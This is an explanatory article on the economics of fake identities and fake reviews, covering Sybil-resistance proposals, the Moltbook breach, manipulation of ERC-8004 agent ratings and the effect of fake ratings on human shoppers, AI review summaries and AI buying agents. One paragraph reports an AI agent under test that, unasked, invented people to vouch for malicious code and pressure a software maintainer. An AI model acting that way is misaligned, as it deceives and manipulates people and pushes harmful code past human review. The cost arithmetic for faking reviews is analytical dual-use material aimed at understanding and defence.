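Short fake comments were cheap before language models were good. The *Methodology* for COTSI, the Cambridge index, cites a 2022–23 study in which €10 bought 200 comments, or about five cents each. A language model can also write longer reviews in distinct voices, answer other people's questions in any major language, and keep a file on each invented customer so that later posts don't contradict earlier ones.

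Operators already use generative AI to run fake accounts. The University of Cambridge mentions a botnet of 1,140 accounts on X that used it to hold automated conversations. The botnet's size is weak evidence of its influence, since accounts that mostly talk to each other may reach nobody, but it suggests that running a thousand personas no longer takes a large staff.

In July 2026, an AI agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute invented several people to vouch for malicious code it had written and to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept it. Nobody had asked it to do this, but the testers had switched off some safety filters. A human reviewer refused the code. In its *Incident Report*, the institute said it had found no resulting harm and could not yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

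The cost of keeping an identity active matters because sites usually check people once and then count them many times. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Identity Creation* that a sign-up cost becomes negligible if the account lasts long enough. A 12-cent verification on an account that stays open for two years costs half a cent a month. They ask how to make the cost of a set of identities keep growing with both their number and the time they stay active. In their definition, keeping s identities active for T periods should cost at least sT/A, where A is the attacker's efficiency advantage and the unit of cost is what an honest user spends on one identity for one period.

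Most checks fail this test because an attacker can pass once and reuse the result, or use one result for many identities. Other checks must be repeated but take almost no resources. If a site only requires each account to send a signed message confirming that it is still in use, one laptop processor core can keep about 80,000 identities active in a two-second window. A monthly fee would pass the test, but it requires a payment system and ties accounts to people's finances.

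Maleki and colleagues propose a calculation that takes a minimum time however many processors work on it, but whose result anyone can check in milliseconds. At the start of each period, a public source publishes a new random number. Every account must run the calculation on an input made from its own key, the period and that number, and submit the result before a common deadline. Nobody can start before the number is published, and two accounts can't share a result because their keys differ. Faster ordinary processors speed up the calculation by a factor of only 2 to 8, whereas specialised hardware speeds up ordinary computing puzzles by a factor of between a thousand and ten million. An attacker who wants 1,000 accounts active in the same period would therefore need about 125 processors running at once, even with the best ordinary ones.

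This is close to Douceur's requirement that everyone take the test at the same time, and it would help where an attacker needs many identities present at once, such as to outvote a committee. It would do much less for product reviews, because the processor time costs under one cent per identity per month and a review seller can use the accounts a few at a time.

### Cards, goods and time

Some parts of a fake identity, such as payment cards and identity documents, don't depend on language. *SoK* (2023), which examines how websites could check that a user is a distinct person in a particular place, gives prices of $25 to $300 for a fake payment card and $200 for a fake identity document. It estimates that maintaining 6,200 fake users would cost an adversary about $17 million a month if the checks forced it to rent premises, hire people and give them fake documents. That is roughly $2,800 per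 user per month, thousands of times the price of a phone code.

Sending physical goods also costs money, and some sites can track whether a parcel arrived. Account age is a less reliable barrier, because an operator can create accounts well in advance and use AI agents to keep them looking active cheaply.

Attackers can also buy accounts from real people. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client on a website for small paid jobs who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or 11 cents each. Different people had opened them and handed over the passwords, so a method that looks for one creator behind many accounts would probably have missed them. These were new accounts, and older ones with a record of purchases would presumably cost more.

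### Dana's invented customers

In the earlier example, eight surviving five-star reports raise Dana's average to 4.25 and her displayed rating from 4 stars to 4.5. Suppose she sells 100 lamps a month. If the Yelp estimate of 5 to 9 percent more revenue per star applied to lamps, half a star would bring her 2.5 to 4.5 extra sales a month, worth $30 to $54 in profit.

The higher rating doesn't last, because honest reports keep arriving. One more four-star report lowers the average to just below 4.25, and the displayed rating returns to 4. To stay above the threshold, Dana needs one surviving false report for every five honest ones. If one buyer in ten writes a report, she needs two surviving false reports a month.

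*Social Media Manipulation 2024*, from the NATO-linked research centre StratCom COE, gives a starting figure for the ban rate, p. In its 2024 experiment, most platforms struggled to remove fake accounts, and X did comparatively well by removing half. If p is 50%, Dana has to create two accounts for each report that survives. Each account needs five cents' worth of text and a phone code, which costs 12 cents, or between 13 and 57 cents if she also pays for failed attempts. If the site requires a purchase, suppose she also loses $9.50 per order in commission and postage by sending the lamps to addresses she controls and reselling them.

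| What the marketplace requires | First eight surviving reports | Later reports, per month |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number | $3–10 | under $3 |
| A phone number and a purchase | $155–162 | about $40 |
| A phone number, a purchase and a separate payment card ($25) | $555–562 | about $140 |

If the site requires only a phone check, Dana recovers the cost of the attack within the first month. If each code costs 50 cents, which COTSI gives as a typical price, the first eight reports would cost $10 to $39, and she would still recover that within two months. Once she has to buy lamps, the monthly cost is within the range of her extra profit, and she would need at least ten months to recover what she spent at the start. If she needs a separate card for each account, she loses money every month. The inputs come from different sites and years, so the order of the three rows is more reliable than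 the amounts.

If only one buyer in fifty writes a report, Dana needs a fifth as many false reports to keep up with the real ones. The attack with purchases then costs about $8 a month, and she recovers her outlay in three to eight months. So a site where few customers write reports is cheaper to corrupt than one where many do, even if both use the same checks.

If AI did the writing for free, Dana would save five cents per account, or about half a percent of the cost once she has to buy lamps. AI could help her much more by making the accounts harder to recognise as hers. If varied writing and habits cut the ban rate from 50% to 20%, she would spend over a third less on each surviving report. That includes spending on cards and postage, which AI can't make cheaper directly.

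### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had almost none of these costs. Agents post, comment and vote there, and collect a reputation score called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how Wiz got into the site's unprotected database at the end of January 2026 and found 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 owners. The site set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that he could register a million in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). A person could also post as an agent by sending an ordinary web request.

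This shows that on a site without limits on registration, identities are free and the number of registered agents is almost useless for estimating the number of parties behind them. It doesn't prove a Sybil attack, since owners may run many agents openly. The agents may also be spread very unevenly among owners. If one person had registered a million agents with a script, the other owners would average about 29 each. Some registered agents may be inactive. The 17,000 owners are accounts rather than verified people, so the real number of owners could be lower.

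The scores are also hard to interpret because anyone who found the key in the site's code could edit posts. Wiz says this puts the integrity of votes and karma in doubt for as long as the database was open. One agent's record that Wiz published shows a karma of 502,223 and only 18 followers. This odd combination could reflect tampering, automated voting or a fault in the site.

Wiz sees the missing limits as a sign of how new such sites are, not as a flaw. Karma on a social network earns its holder little money, so V was probably small, as was the cost. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of how hard attackers would try on sites where a high score brings an agent paying customers.

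## How false ratings move a score: an open registry for AI agents

The cost of an attack depends on the price of each false rating and how many the attacker needs. The number needed depends on how many honest ratings already exist and how the site combines them. Marketplaces seldom publish enough data for outsiders to count false ratings. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for AI agents, makes every rating public, so researchers can test how easily its scores can be changed and look for signs of who is changing them.

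### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a product has n ratings averaging m, on a scale whose top rating is v. An attacker who adds k top ratings changes the average to (nm + kv) / (n + k). Setting this equal to a target t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − m) / (v − t)

A product with 50 ratings averaging 4.0 therefore needs 50 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 50 false five-star ratings to reach 4.5. Reaching 4.9 would take 450, because each five-star rating is only a tenth of a star above that target.

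Suppression, which lowers the average of n ratings from m to t, takes n(m − t) / (t − b) false ratings at b, the lowest rating on the scale. Lowering the average of 50 ratings from 4.5 to 4.0 takes 50 × 0.5 / 3 = 8.3 one-star ratings, so nine bring it below 4.0.

Both numbers grow in proportion to n, so popular products are harder to attack. A product with 5,000 ratings averaging 4.0, for example, needs 5,000 false ones to reach 4.5. The share of false ratings required does not depend on n. It is half of all ratings in the inflation example and about one in seven in the suppression example.

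This assumes that the rating scale has a minimum and a maximum. If a site accepted any number as a rating, a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm would move the average of n ratings from m to any target t. For example, one rating of −21 would lower the average of the 50 ratings from 4.5 to exactly 4.0.

### Medians, trimmed averages and weights

Statisticians compare ways of combining data by their breakdown point, the share of bad values that can move the result any distance. The breakdown point of an average is zero, because a single value can do this if it is extreme enough. A rating scale with a minimum and maximum limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. On a one-to-five scale, if a tenth of the ratings are false, they can lower an average of 4.5 by up to 0.35.

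The median, the middle rating when all are in order, has a breakdown point of one half, which means it stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as false ones are in the minority. Suppose the 50 ratings averaging 4.5 are 30 fives, 16 fours, 3 threes and a two. Their median is 5. Nine false one-star ratings lower the average to 3.97 but leave the median at 5. It would take 42 to pull the median below 4.

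That range can be wide, however. Suppose the product averaging 4.0 has 18 fives, 18 fours, 10 threes and 4 twos, with a median of 4. Fourteen false five-star ratings raise the median to 4.5, while raising the average to 4.5 took fifty. So where customers disagree, the median can be easier to inflate than the average. It also gives buyers less information, since every product with more than half its ratings at five stars has a median of 5.

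A trimmed average drops a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. If it drops a fifth at each end, it withstands false ratings up to about a fifth of the total. In the example with nine one-star ratings, the trimmed average falls from about 4.7 to about 4.5.

Weighted scores give some reviewers more influence than others. If accounts with no purchase history each count for a tenth of a vote, the attacker needs 84 one-star ratings from such accounts instead of nine. The effect of false ratings on a weighted score depends on their share of the total weight, so a weighted median withstands false ratings that carry up to half the weight. But an attacker who holds accounts with five votes each needs only two of them instead of nine ordinary accounts. Weighting helps to the extent that weight is harder to get than an account.

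### How ERC-8004 works

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold smart contracts, which are programs that anyone can call for a small fee. Users act through wallets, addresses that each have their own secret key, and software can create a new wallet instantly and for free. Singh (2026) describes ERC-8004 as an August 2025 proposal from people at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It aims to let agents from different organisations deal with each other without existing trust. Its contracts went live on Ethereum at the end of January 2026, and other blockchains have their own copies.

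The standard has three registries. Suppose Dana builds an agent that writes product descriptions for other sellers. She registers it in the identity registry, which gives it a numbered digital token. She can attach a file listing the agent's name, what it does, how to reach it and which wallet takes payment. Ratings attach to the agent's number and the token can be transferred, so anyone who buys the token also gets the agent's ratings.

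To leave feedback in the reputation registry, a customer's wallet submits the agent's number, a value, and up to two tags that describe what the value measures. The customer can add a link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. Other programs can then retrieve the average value that a chosen list of reviewers gave under a chosen tag.

The validation registry is for independent checks. Dana could ask a validator to redo one of her agent's jobs and post a result from 0 to 100. Such checks could make up for weak feedback, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working copy of this registry on the blockchains they studied.

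The contract rejects ratings from the addresses of an agent's owner and any operators the owner has approved, so Dana can't rate her agent from her own wallet. But she can make a new wallet, send it a few cents for fees and rate the agent from there. With twenty new wallets, she can post ratings that appear to come from twenty different customers. This works because the contract compares addresses and doesn't check who holds the keys, which is the situation in Douceur's proof.

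Earlier versions of the design were stricter. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required reviewers to register, and an agent that accepted a task had to authorise its customer to leave feedback. A later draft published by Ethereum dropped registration for reviewers but kept the authorisation, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contract now in use requires no authorisation and accepts any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

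The authorisation rule would have made suppression harder, since Dana would not have authorised a rival's wallet that hadn't hired her agent, but a rival could still have hired the agent once and complained. The rule would have done nothing against inflation, because Dana could have authorised her own wallets, and it would have let her refuse a customer who seemed likely to complain. Even according to the draft, pre-authorisation "only partially mitigates spam".

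### What the registries held in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch of the contracts to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files linked in those records and payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request automatically.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
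|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
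| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many are in use. On BNB Smart Chain and, in a few cases, elsewhere, 49,187 agents share the same one-sentence description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent". On Ethereum, 53% of registrations have no link to a file.

A separate study, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, also found thin records. On Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, 95% of agents had no feedback, and only 35 had ratings from more than four wallets. More active agents tended to have better reputations, though this may only mean that they have more chances to collect feedback.

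### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average must meet to be reliable under attack: commensurability, robustness, groundedness and economic soundness. They find that the registry fails all four.

Ratings are commensurable when they all measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets developers choose their own tags and units. On Base, 732 records list an agent's revenue in dollars, averaging about 1,640, and 2,946 records tagged "trade" are all zero. An agent with one rating of 90 and one revenue record of 1,600 has an unfiltered average of 845. Filtering by tag helps only if everyone uses the tag the same way. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100, and half of the 19 ratings are 4 or lower.

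A score is robust if a minority of hostile ratings can't move it arbitrarily far. The registry's average score isn't robust, because the contract accepts almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack but barely protect most agents, because they have so few ratings. An agent with one honest rating of 80 reaches an average of 90 with one false rating of 100. An agent with 50 ratings averaging 80 would need 50 false ones to reach the same average, which would cost 14 cents on Base and $2.75 on Ethereum at the median fee.

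Groundedness means that each rating reflects a real dealing between reviewer and agent. Hardly any records declare such a dealing, and nobody checks those that do. A reviewer might have paid without declaring it, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment in the form that x402 uses, and the other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Those reviewers may still have used the agents they rated, since they could have used a free service, or paid from another wallet or by an ordinary transfer, but a buyer reading the scores has no evidence that they did.

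A reputation system is economically sound if moving a score costs more than the attacker can gain from it. A single top rating lifts the median rated agent's score above 90, the study's threshold for a trusted agent, so the median attack costs one fee. On Base, the median agent with at least one identifiable payment had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The cost covers the fee for one rating and leaves out the work of setting up and funding wallets, although this probably adds only cents. More importantly, the $0.70 is what an agent has already earned, while an attacker cares about what a better score would add. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether scores affect buyers' choices or cause losses. In the previous section's cost formula, the cost of a false identity on the registry is close to zero, but the extra profit may also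 be close to zero for an agent that has earned only 70 cents. Some agents may handle larger sums, since the study left out payments to shared wallets and payments held in escrow.

### How well the Sybil flags work

The flags are based on who first funded each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet needs the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the ledger records who sent the first amount. If Dana funds wallets A and B from her main wallet, and A then funds C, all three wallets trace back to her. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original funder and treated each group as a candidate campaign. They also merged groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.

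Accounts with the same funder may belong to unrelated people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and exchanges often send withdrawals to thousands of customers from the same few wallets, so those customers would look like one group. Platforms that pay new users' first fees would make those users look like a group too. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders, but they don't describe excluding exchange wallets or report a false positive rate.

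Excluding smart contracts also causes the rule to miss some suspicious wallets. The clearest case on Base is a group of 80 wallets that one operator funded through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards. The rule would miss this group if it relied on the contract's payments. The researchers found the group by tracing who had called the contract. The flagged share could therefore be too high or too low.

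The paper's main evidence for the flags is how the groups behave, and it is strongest on BNB Smart Chain. There, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain, and posted 6,295 of them in one day. Twenty separate customers are unlikely to have written more than a thousand reviews each, so most of the ratings there are unreliable even if every other flagged reviewer is honest. The finding that 3,356 agents are left with no ratings depends more on the other flagged wallets, since this group rated only 312 of those agents. But the other 25 or so flagged wallets also wrote about 260 ratings each.

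The purpose of the 20 wallets is less clear. Nearly three quarters of their ratings were 70, an odd choice for someone selling praise. When the researchers removed the flagged ratings, the median agent's score rose by about 9 points among agents that still had ratings. The wallets could belong to a project that was testing its software or filling the registry to make it look busy.

The case against the flagged reviewers is weaker on Ethereum. They make up 73.5% of reviewers but wrote only 41.4% of the ratings, about three each, compared with about eleven each for unflagged reviewers. One would expect ordinary customers to leave a few ratings per wallet, even if they all used the same exchange.

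Xiong and colleagues find signs of inflation on Ethereum. One group of nine wallets gave three agents 90 ratings, 89% of which were scores of 100. Among agents that had a working service and kept some unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by about 16 points. Part of that drop could come from mixed scales, because some of Ethereum's records are automatic checks that post a 1 when an agent is reachable. Removing a real customer's 100 and leaving the 1 would lower an agent's score even if none of its ratings were false.

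Base has the highest share of flagged reviewers, and the group of 80 wallets accounts for only 800 of its ratings. Other data also suggest that most of Base's feedback doesn't come from customers. Of the 28,592 rated agents, 11,800 had no registration file, so a customer couldn't have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them. Many of the tags refer to risk scores and look like the output of automated assessment. But a single service that openly scores every agent in the registry would produce the same pattern, and it would mislead only readers who took its wallets for separate customers.

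The payment records on Base are the most awkward evidence for the method. Reviewers declared a payment for 770 ratings, and the method flagged 92.6% of these, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the declarations are worthless because anyone can fill in the field. But 669 of the records quote x402 payment references, all of which match real transactions, and all but one of those transactions went to the same marketplace's escrow account. Reviewers may have copied references from other people's payments, paid their own agents, or been genuine customers who got their first funds through the same platform. The study can't tell these cases apart because it couldn't reliably match escrow payments to the agents that earned them.

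Across the three blockchains, the shares of Sybil reviewers depend on the flags, but the findings that most ratings lack evidence and that scores are cheap to move do not. A second set of results in the paper gives slightly different shares of agents left without ratings (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%).

### The case for leaving scores to others

Ethereum's draft standard warns that summaries without a filter on reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and its designers never presented the raw average as a measure of trust. The designers expect separate services to judge reviewers and calculate scores, while the registry only makes the ratings public in a common format. The contract now calculates a summary only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers, and Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, repeats this requirement.

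There is a good argument for this division of labour. No single formula suits both a pizza order and a medical diagnosis, and a formula fixed in the contract would give attackers a permanent target. Competing scoring services can change their methods when attackers adapt.

The filter protects only callers who already know which reviewers to trust. A developer can also use the registry to list everyone who has rated an agent, pass that whole list to the summary function, and get the raw average back. At least one specification from another project, HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, collects each agent's average rating and number of ratings from ERC-8004 and passes the averages on to other software.

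Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* combines four measures, including one for Sybil resistance, while Helixa ignores the contract's average and calculates its own score. Xiong and colleagues object that such services still work from the same ratings, few of which are linked to a verifiable dealing. They also say that the system for rating reviewers, which the standard relies on, doesn't exist yet. If it did, whoever ran it would become the kind of hidden authority that Douceur found behind other supposedly open systems. Ratings computed from trust links would reduce the dependence on such an authority, but they would need some trusted starting points.

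### Changes to the design

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry give each tag a fixed unit and range and use a median or trimmed average in its default summary. They also recommend limiting how much any one reviewer can contribute, since one wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They say that each rating should refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a settled payment, and that influence should cost more as the value at stake rises.

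Some projects have already adopted parts of this. For example, a project called Nuwa modified its copy of the contracts to restrict ratings to between 0 and 100. By the earlier arithmetic, this stops a single extreme rating, but false ratings can still distort the score of an agent with only two or three ratings.

Xiong and colleagues also propose treating reviewers with the same funder as one party and limiting their combined influence. The scores would then have the same weakness as the flags. Everyone who funded a wallet from the same exchange could end up sharing one vote, while an attacker could avoid the limit by withdrawing from several exchanges. The owners of the wallets in the study had little reason to hide their funding, so the method would probably catch fewer wallets once it affected scores.

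The researchers reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving its comments. Their version of 20 October 2026 still presents the changes as proposals for a future revision of ERC-8004. Quicknode listed the standard as a draft in May, so it could still change. Any change would have to deal with existing records, and the number of agents is growing quickly. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agent identities on three blockchains in May, and *AgentValve* reported more than 550,000 across blockchain-based markets by October.

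## What fake ratings do to buyers, human and automated

Fake ratings do harm only if buyers act on them. Researchers have tracked Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews and measured the effects on their sales, rivals and customers. Most of this evidence concerns hired human reviewers rather than Sybil identities, but shoppers can't tell which kind wrote a fake five-star review, so the effect on them should be much the same.

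### Two harms

False praise misleads people about the product it describes. If a seller buys enough five-star reviews to lift a poor lamp from 3.5 stars to 4.5, some people will buy it who would have been happier with another lamp or none. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, call this harm misinformation. They call a second harm mistrust, which arises when shoppers know that some sellers cheat but not which ones. Mistrust also harms sellers who have never bought a review.

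A careful shopper who sees a rating R would expect a quality of

P × Q + (1 − P) × R

where P is the chance that a seller with that rating bought reviews, and Q is the rating such a seller would deserve. Suppose Dana is honest and her lamp has 4.5 stars. If shoppers see a 40% chance that a 4.5-star seller has cheated, and think a cheat's lamp would deserve 3.5, they treat hers as a 4.1-star lamp. A 4-star lamp arouses less suspicion. If they put its seller's chance of cheating at 20%, they treat it as a 3.9-star lamp. Dana's lead has shrunk from half a star to a fifth of a star, though neither seller has done anything wrong.

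### How mistrust could unravel a market

The smaller lead matters because better products cost sellers more. Suppose Dana could switch to a flimsier lamp that costs her $2 less. The $2.40 premium that a good rating earned in the postcard experiment would cover the extra cost of the better lamp. If mistrust cuts that premium in proportion to her lead, to 96 cents, it would no longer cover the $2 difference.

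She can then sell the flimsier lamp, leave the market, or buy reviews to win back her lead. Each choice lowers the share of good lamps among those with high ratings, so shoppers have reason to trust ratings even less. The next honest seller then earns a smaller premium than Dana did, and this could continue until the market is full of Akerlof's lemons.

Several things could stop the process earlier. Mistrust makes false reviews less valuable to sellers, so buying should level off where one more false review earns only what it costs. The less a false review costs, the less trust remains at that point. At five cents, one can be worth buying even when shoppers hardly believe it. Disappointed customers also write reviews, which pull an inflated score back down. And shoppers can turn to other signs of quality, such as a known brand or free returns. But a newcomer has no known brand, so the market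 might survive but become hard for new sellers to enter.

This account assumes that worse sellers do most of the cheating, which some economists dispute. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) discusses a 2006 model by Dellarocas in which each rise in a rating brings more extra sales than the last. In that model, good sellers gain the most from fake reviews and buy most of them, so a high rating still points to a good product. A good new seller might also buy a few reviews to get noticed, in which case fake reviews would work more like advertising than fraud.

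### The market for bought reviews

He and colleagues tested these views by watching sellers buy reviews in private Facebook groups. In 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members, though some people probably belonged to several. A seller posts a picture of a product, and a member buys it on Amazon and posts a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer really bought the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase.

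Over nine months, research assistants recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers, and the researchers followed those products on Amazon. Many already had plenty of reviews, and their average rating was slightly higher than that of comparable products.

In a short overview of the study, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He and colleagues report that the number of new reviews nearly doubled once recruiting began. The average rating in those reviews rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the products' higher positions in Amazon's search results lasted more than four weeks.

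Many of the sellers also cut their prices and advertised more at the same time, which could explain the extra sales. To isolate the effect of fake reviews, He and colleagues used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during this period got little or no boost in ratings, but otherwise behaved like the other sellers. By comparing the two groups, they estimate that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

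Sales fell after sellers stopped recruiting. Within eight weeks, the average of new ratings had dropped from 4.4 stars to 4.1, and the share of one-star reviews had risen. Some of this change came from the loss of paid five-star reviews. But 4.1 is lower than the 4.3 these products averaged before recruiting began, and the one-star reviews focused more on product quality than others did. In the published version of the paper, He and colleagues conclude that sellers use fake reviews mostly for low-quality products, which counts against Dellarocas's model in this market.

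Real customers' complaints thus limited the effect of the fake ratings, but only after those customers had bought the product. Amazon acted even more slowly, deleting about half of these products' reviews after more than 100 days on average.

### What each harm costs

Gandhi and colleagues used data on the same kind of products to estimate the two harms separately. To measure how suspicious shoppers are, they first asked 401 people to look at ten Amazon product pages each and guess the chance that the seller had bought reviews. The average guess was 42% for sellers who had and 39% for sellers who hadn't. In a second survey, 100 people could also read some of the reviews, and the averages were even closer, at 35.2% and 34.8%.

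The payment rule may have distorted these answers. Someone who answered x% earned x cents if the seller had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if not. A person who thought the chance was 40% would earn the most on average by answering 0%. So the true level of suspicion is uncertain, but the rule doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling the two kinds of seller apart.

Respondents were most suspicious of high ratings. Among products with the fewest reviews, the average guess was 31% for those with the lowest ratings and 49% for those with the highest. This hurts honest newcomers, since a good new product has few reviews, most of them five-star. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, a large number of reviews is one of the best signs of a credible rating, but respondents paid little attention to it.

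The researchers then estimated product quality, which they define as the chance that a real customer leaves a five-star review. They put the average at 0.64 for honest products and 0.41 for products with bought reviews. Asked to assume that a product had fake reviews, survey respondents guessed on average that 38% of its reviews were fake. At that share, 63% of the reviews for the average product with bought reviews would have five stars (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.41), so a shopper who trusted the ratings would see almost no difference from the average honest product.

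Gandhi and colleagues fitted a demand model to weekly Amazon data and simulated the market with and without each harm, letting sellers adjust their prices. The table, calculated from their simulated totals, shows changes from a market with no fake reviews and full trust.

| | Fake reviews, shoppers trust ratings | No fake reviews, shoppers suspicious | Fake reviews, shoppers suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
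| Shoppers' welfare | −0.79% | +0.15% | −0.68% |
| Profits of sellers who buy reviews | +30% | −3.5% | +28% |
| Profits of honest sellers | −3.2% | −1.7% | −4.9% |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

Almost all the harm to shoppers comes from misinformation. Together, misinformation and mistrust cost the average shopper about 15 cents, though the draft's introduction gives 24 cents, or 1% of the median price. Mistrust leads people to buy the wrong things, but mostly things that are only slightly worse for them. Overall, it leaves shoppers a little better off, because sellers who can no longer stand out through their ratings have to compete on price. That saving comes out of honest sellers' profits.

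In this draft, honest sellers lose about twice as much from misinformation as from mistrust. UCLA Anderson Review, which summarises a 2025 version of the paper, reports instead that mistrust hurts them more. Its figures for the change in unit sales, +27.2% for sellers who cheat and −4.4% for honest sellers, are close to the draft's +25.4% and −4.1%.

Shoppers' mistrust seems to do little to deter cheating. Suspicion at the level the survey found lowers the profit gain from fake reviews only from 30% to 28%, because shoppers suspect honest sellers almost as much as dishonest ones. A bought review also costs little. The seller loses the product and about a quarter of its price in commission, tax and payment fees. For Dana's lamp, that comes to $25.50, which two or three extra sales would cover.

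According to the model, most sellers who were already buying reviews recovered the cost of their first one within a few quarters. About half of honest sellers would recover that cost within two years if they bought one. The model leaves out fines, bans and conscience, which probably explain why many of those sellers stay honest. Buying negative reviews of a rival is far less profitable, partly because some of the customers the rival loses go to other competitors.

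Amazon has mixed incentives to remove fake reviews. According to the draft's text, they slightly raise its revenue, but the simulated totals show a loss of about 1%. In a revised version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. If Amazon quietly removed them and shoppers stayed suspicious, its revenue would at first fall by another 0.8%. In the simulations, Amazon earns the most when fake reviews are common and everyone believes them.

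Total unit sales fall by only 0.3% in the simulations, so these results don't show a market unravelling. But the sellers and products stay the same throughout, so sellers can't leave the market or switch to lower-quality products. The simulations can therefore measure how much mistrust reduces an honest seller's profit, but not how the seller would respond.

Misinformation harmed buyers much more in an experiment than in the Amazon simulations. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, had 10,000 people in Britain choose among five products on a site resembling Amazon. Fake reviews made people more likely to choose the inferior product, which cost them about 12 cents for each dollar spent. One likely reason for the difference is that the fake reviews praised one of only five products, all equally priced, whereas cheats make only about a sixth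 of the sales in the simulations. People who distrusted reviews were less affected, and a warning about fake reviews cut the harm by 44%.

### When software reads the reviews

Many shoppers no longer read individual reviews. Since August 2023, Amazon has shown an AI-written summary above them. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, explain how this summary favours paid reviews. The system finds the themes that reviewers mention most, then judges sentiment using only the reviews that mention them, whereas an average rating gives each review equal weight. Real customers describe varied personal experiences, while paid reviewers write long, glowing reviews about the same general merits. A larger share of paid reviews therefore mention a common theme and count towards the summary.

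Amazon's summaries of products likely to have fake reviews were more positive than the products' average ratings would suggest. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of these products improved by about 20%, while those of products that Amazon sells itself got about 10% worse. Zhai and Ching could directly identify products with fake reviews in only some of their data and relied partly on grades from a review-checking service, so the two groups may differ in other ways. However, the bias disappeared among expensive products, where fake reviews cost more to buy.

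Buying agents also choose the product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, agents built on three 2025 models each saw a page of eight products from a mock online shop and picked one. The researchers randomly shuffled the positions and varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored" to measure the effect of each.

For a product that AI agents would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raised that share to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. In GPT-4.1's choices, the extra 0.1 stars offset a price increase of 67%, and doubling the number of reviews offset an increase of 37%.

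Dana's eight invented customers raise her average by 0.15 stars and her number of reviews by a fifth. If the marketplace showed exact averages, these estimates imply that an agent that had been choosing her lamp 10% of the time would choose it about 20% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4, 21% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31% with GPT-4.1. At monthly sales of 100 lamps, doubling her sales would bring in an extra $1,200 a month. Within the first month, that would cover even the most expensive version of the attack, which lost money with human customers.

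The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between agents and human customers. The estimate for humans came from the revenue of restaurants rated on Yelp, while the agents chose from a single page with nothing to click on. Newer models may also behave differently. But the earlier experiments that compared agents with people found a difference in the same direction.

A false rating can also influence an agent by raising a product's search position. Fake reviews moved products up in Amazon's results, and all three models preferred the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made it about five times as likely to be chosen. Telling the agents to ignore position or giving them a plain ranked list instead of a web page made little difference.

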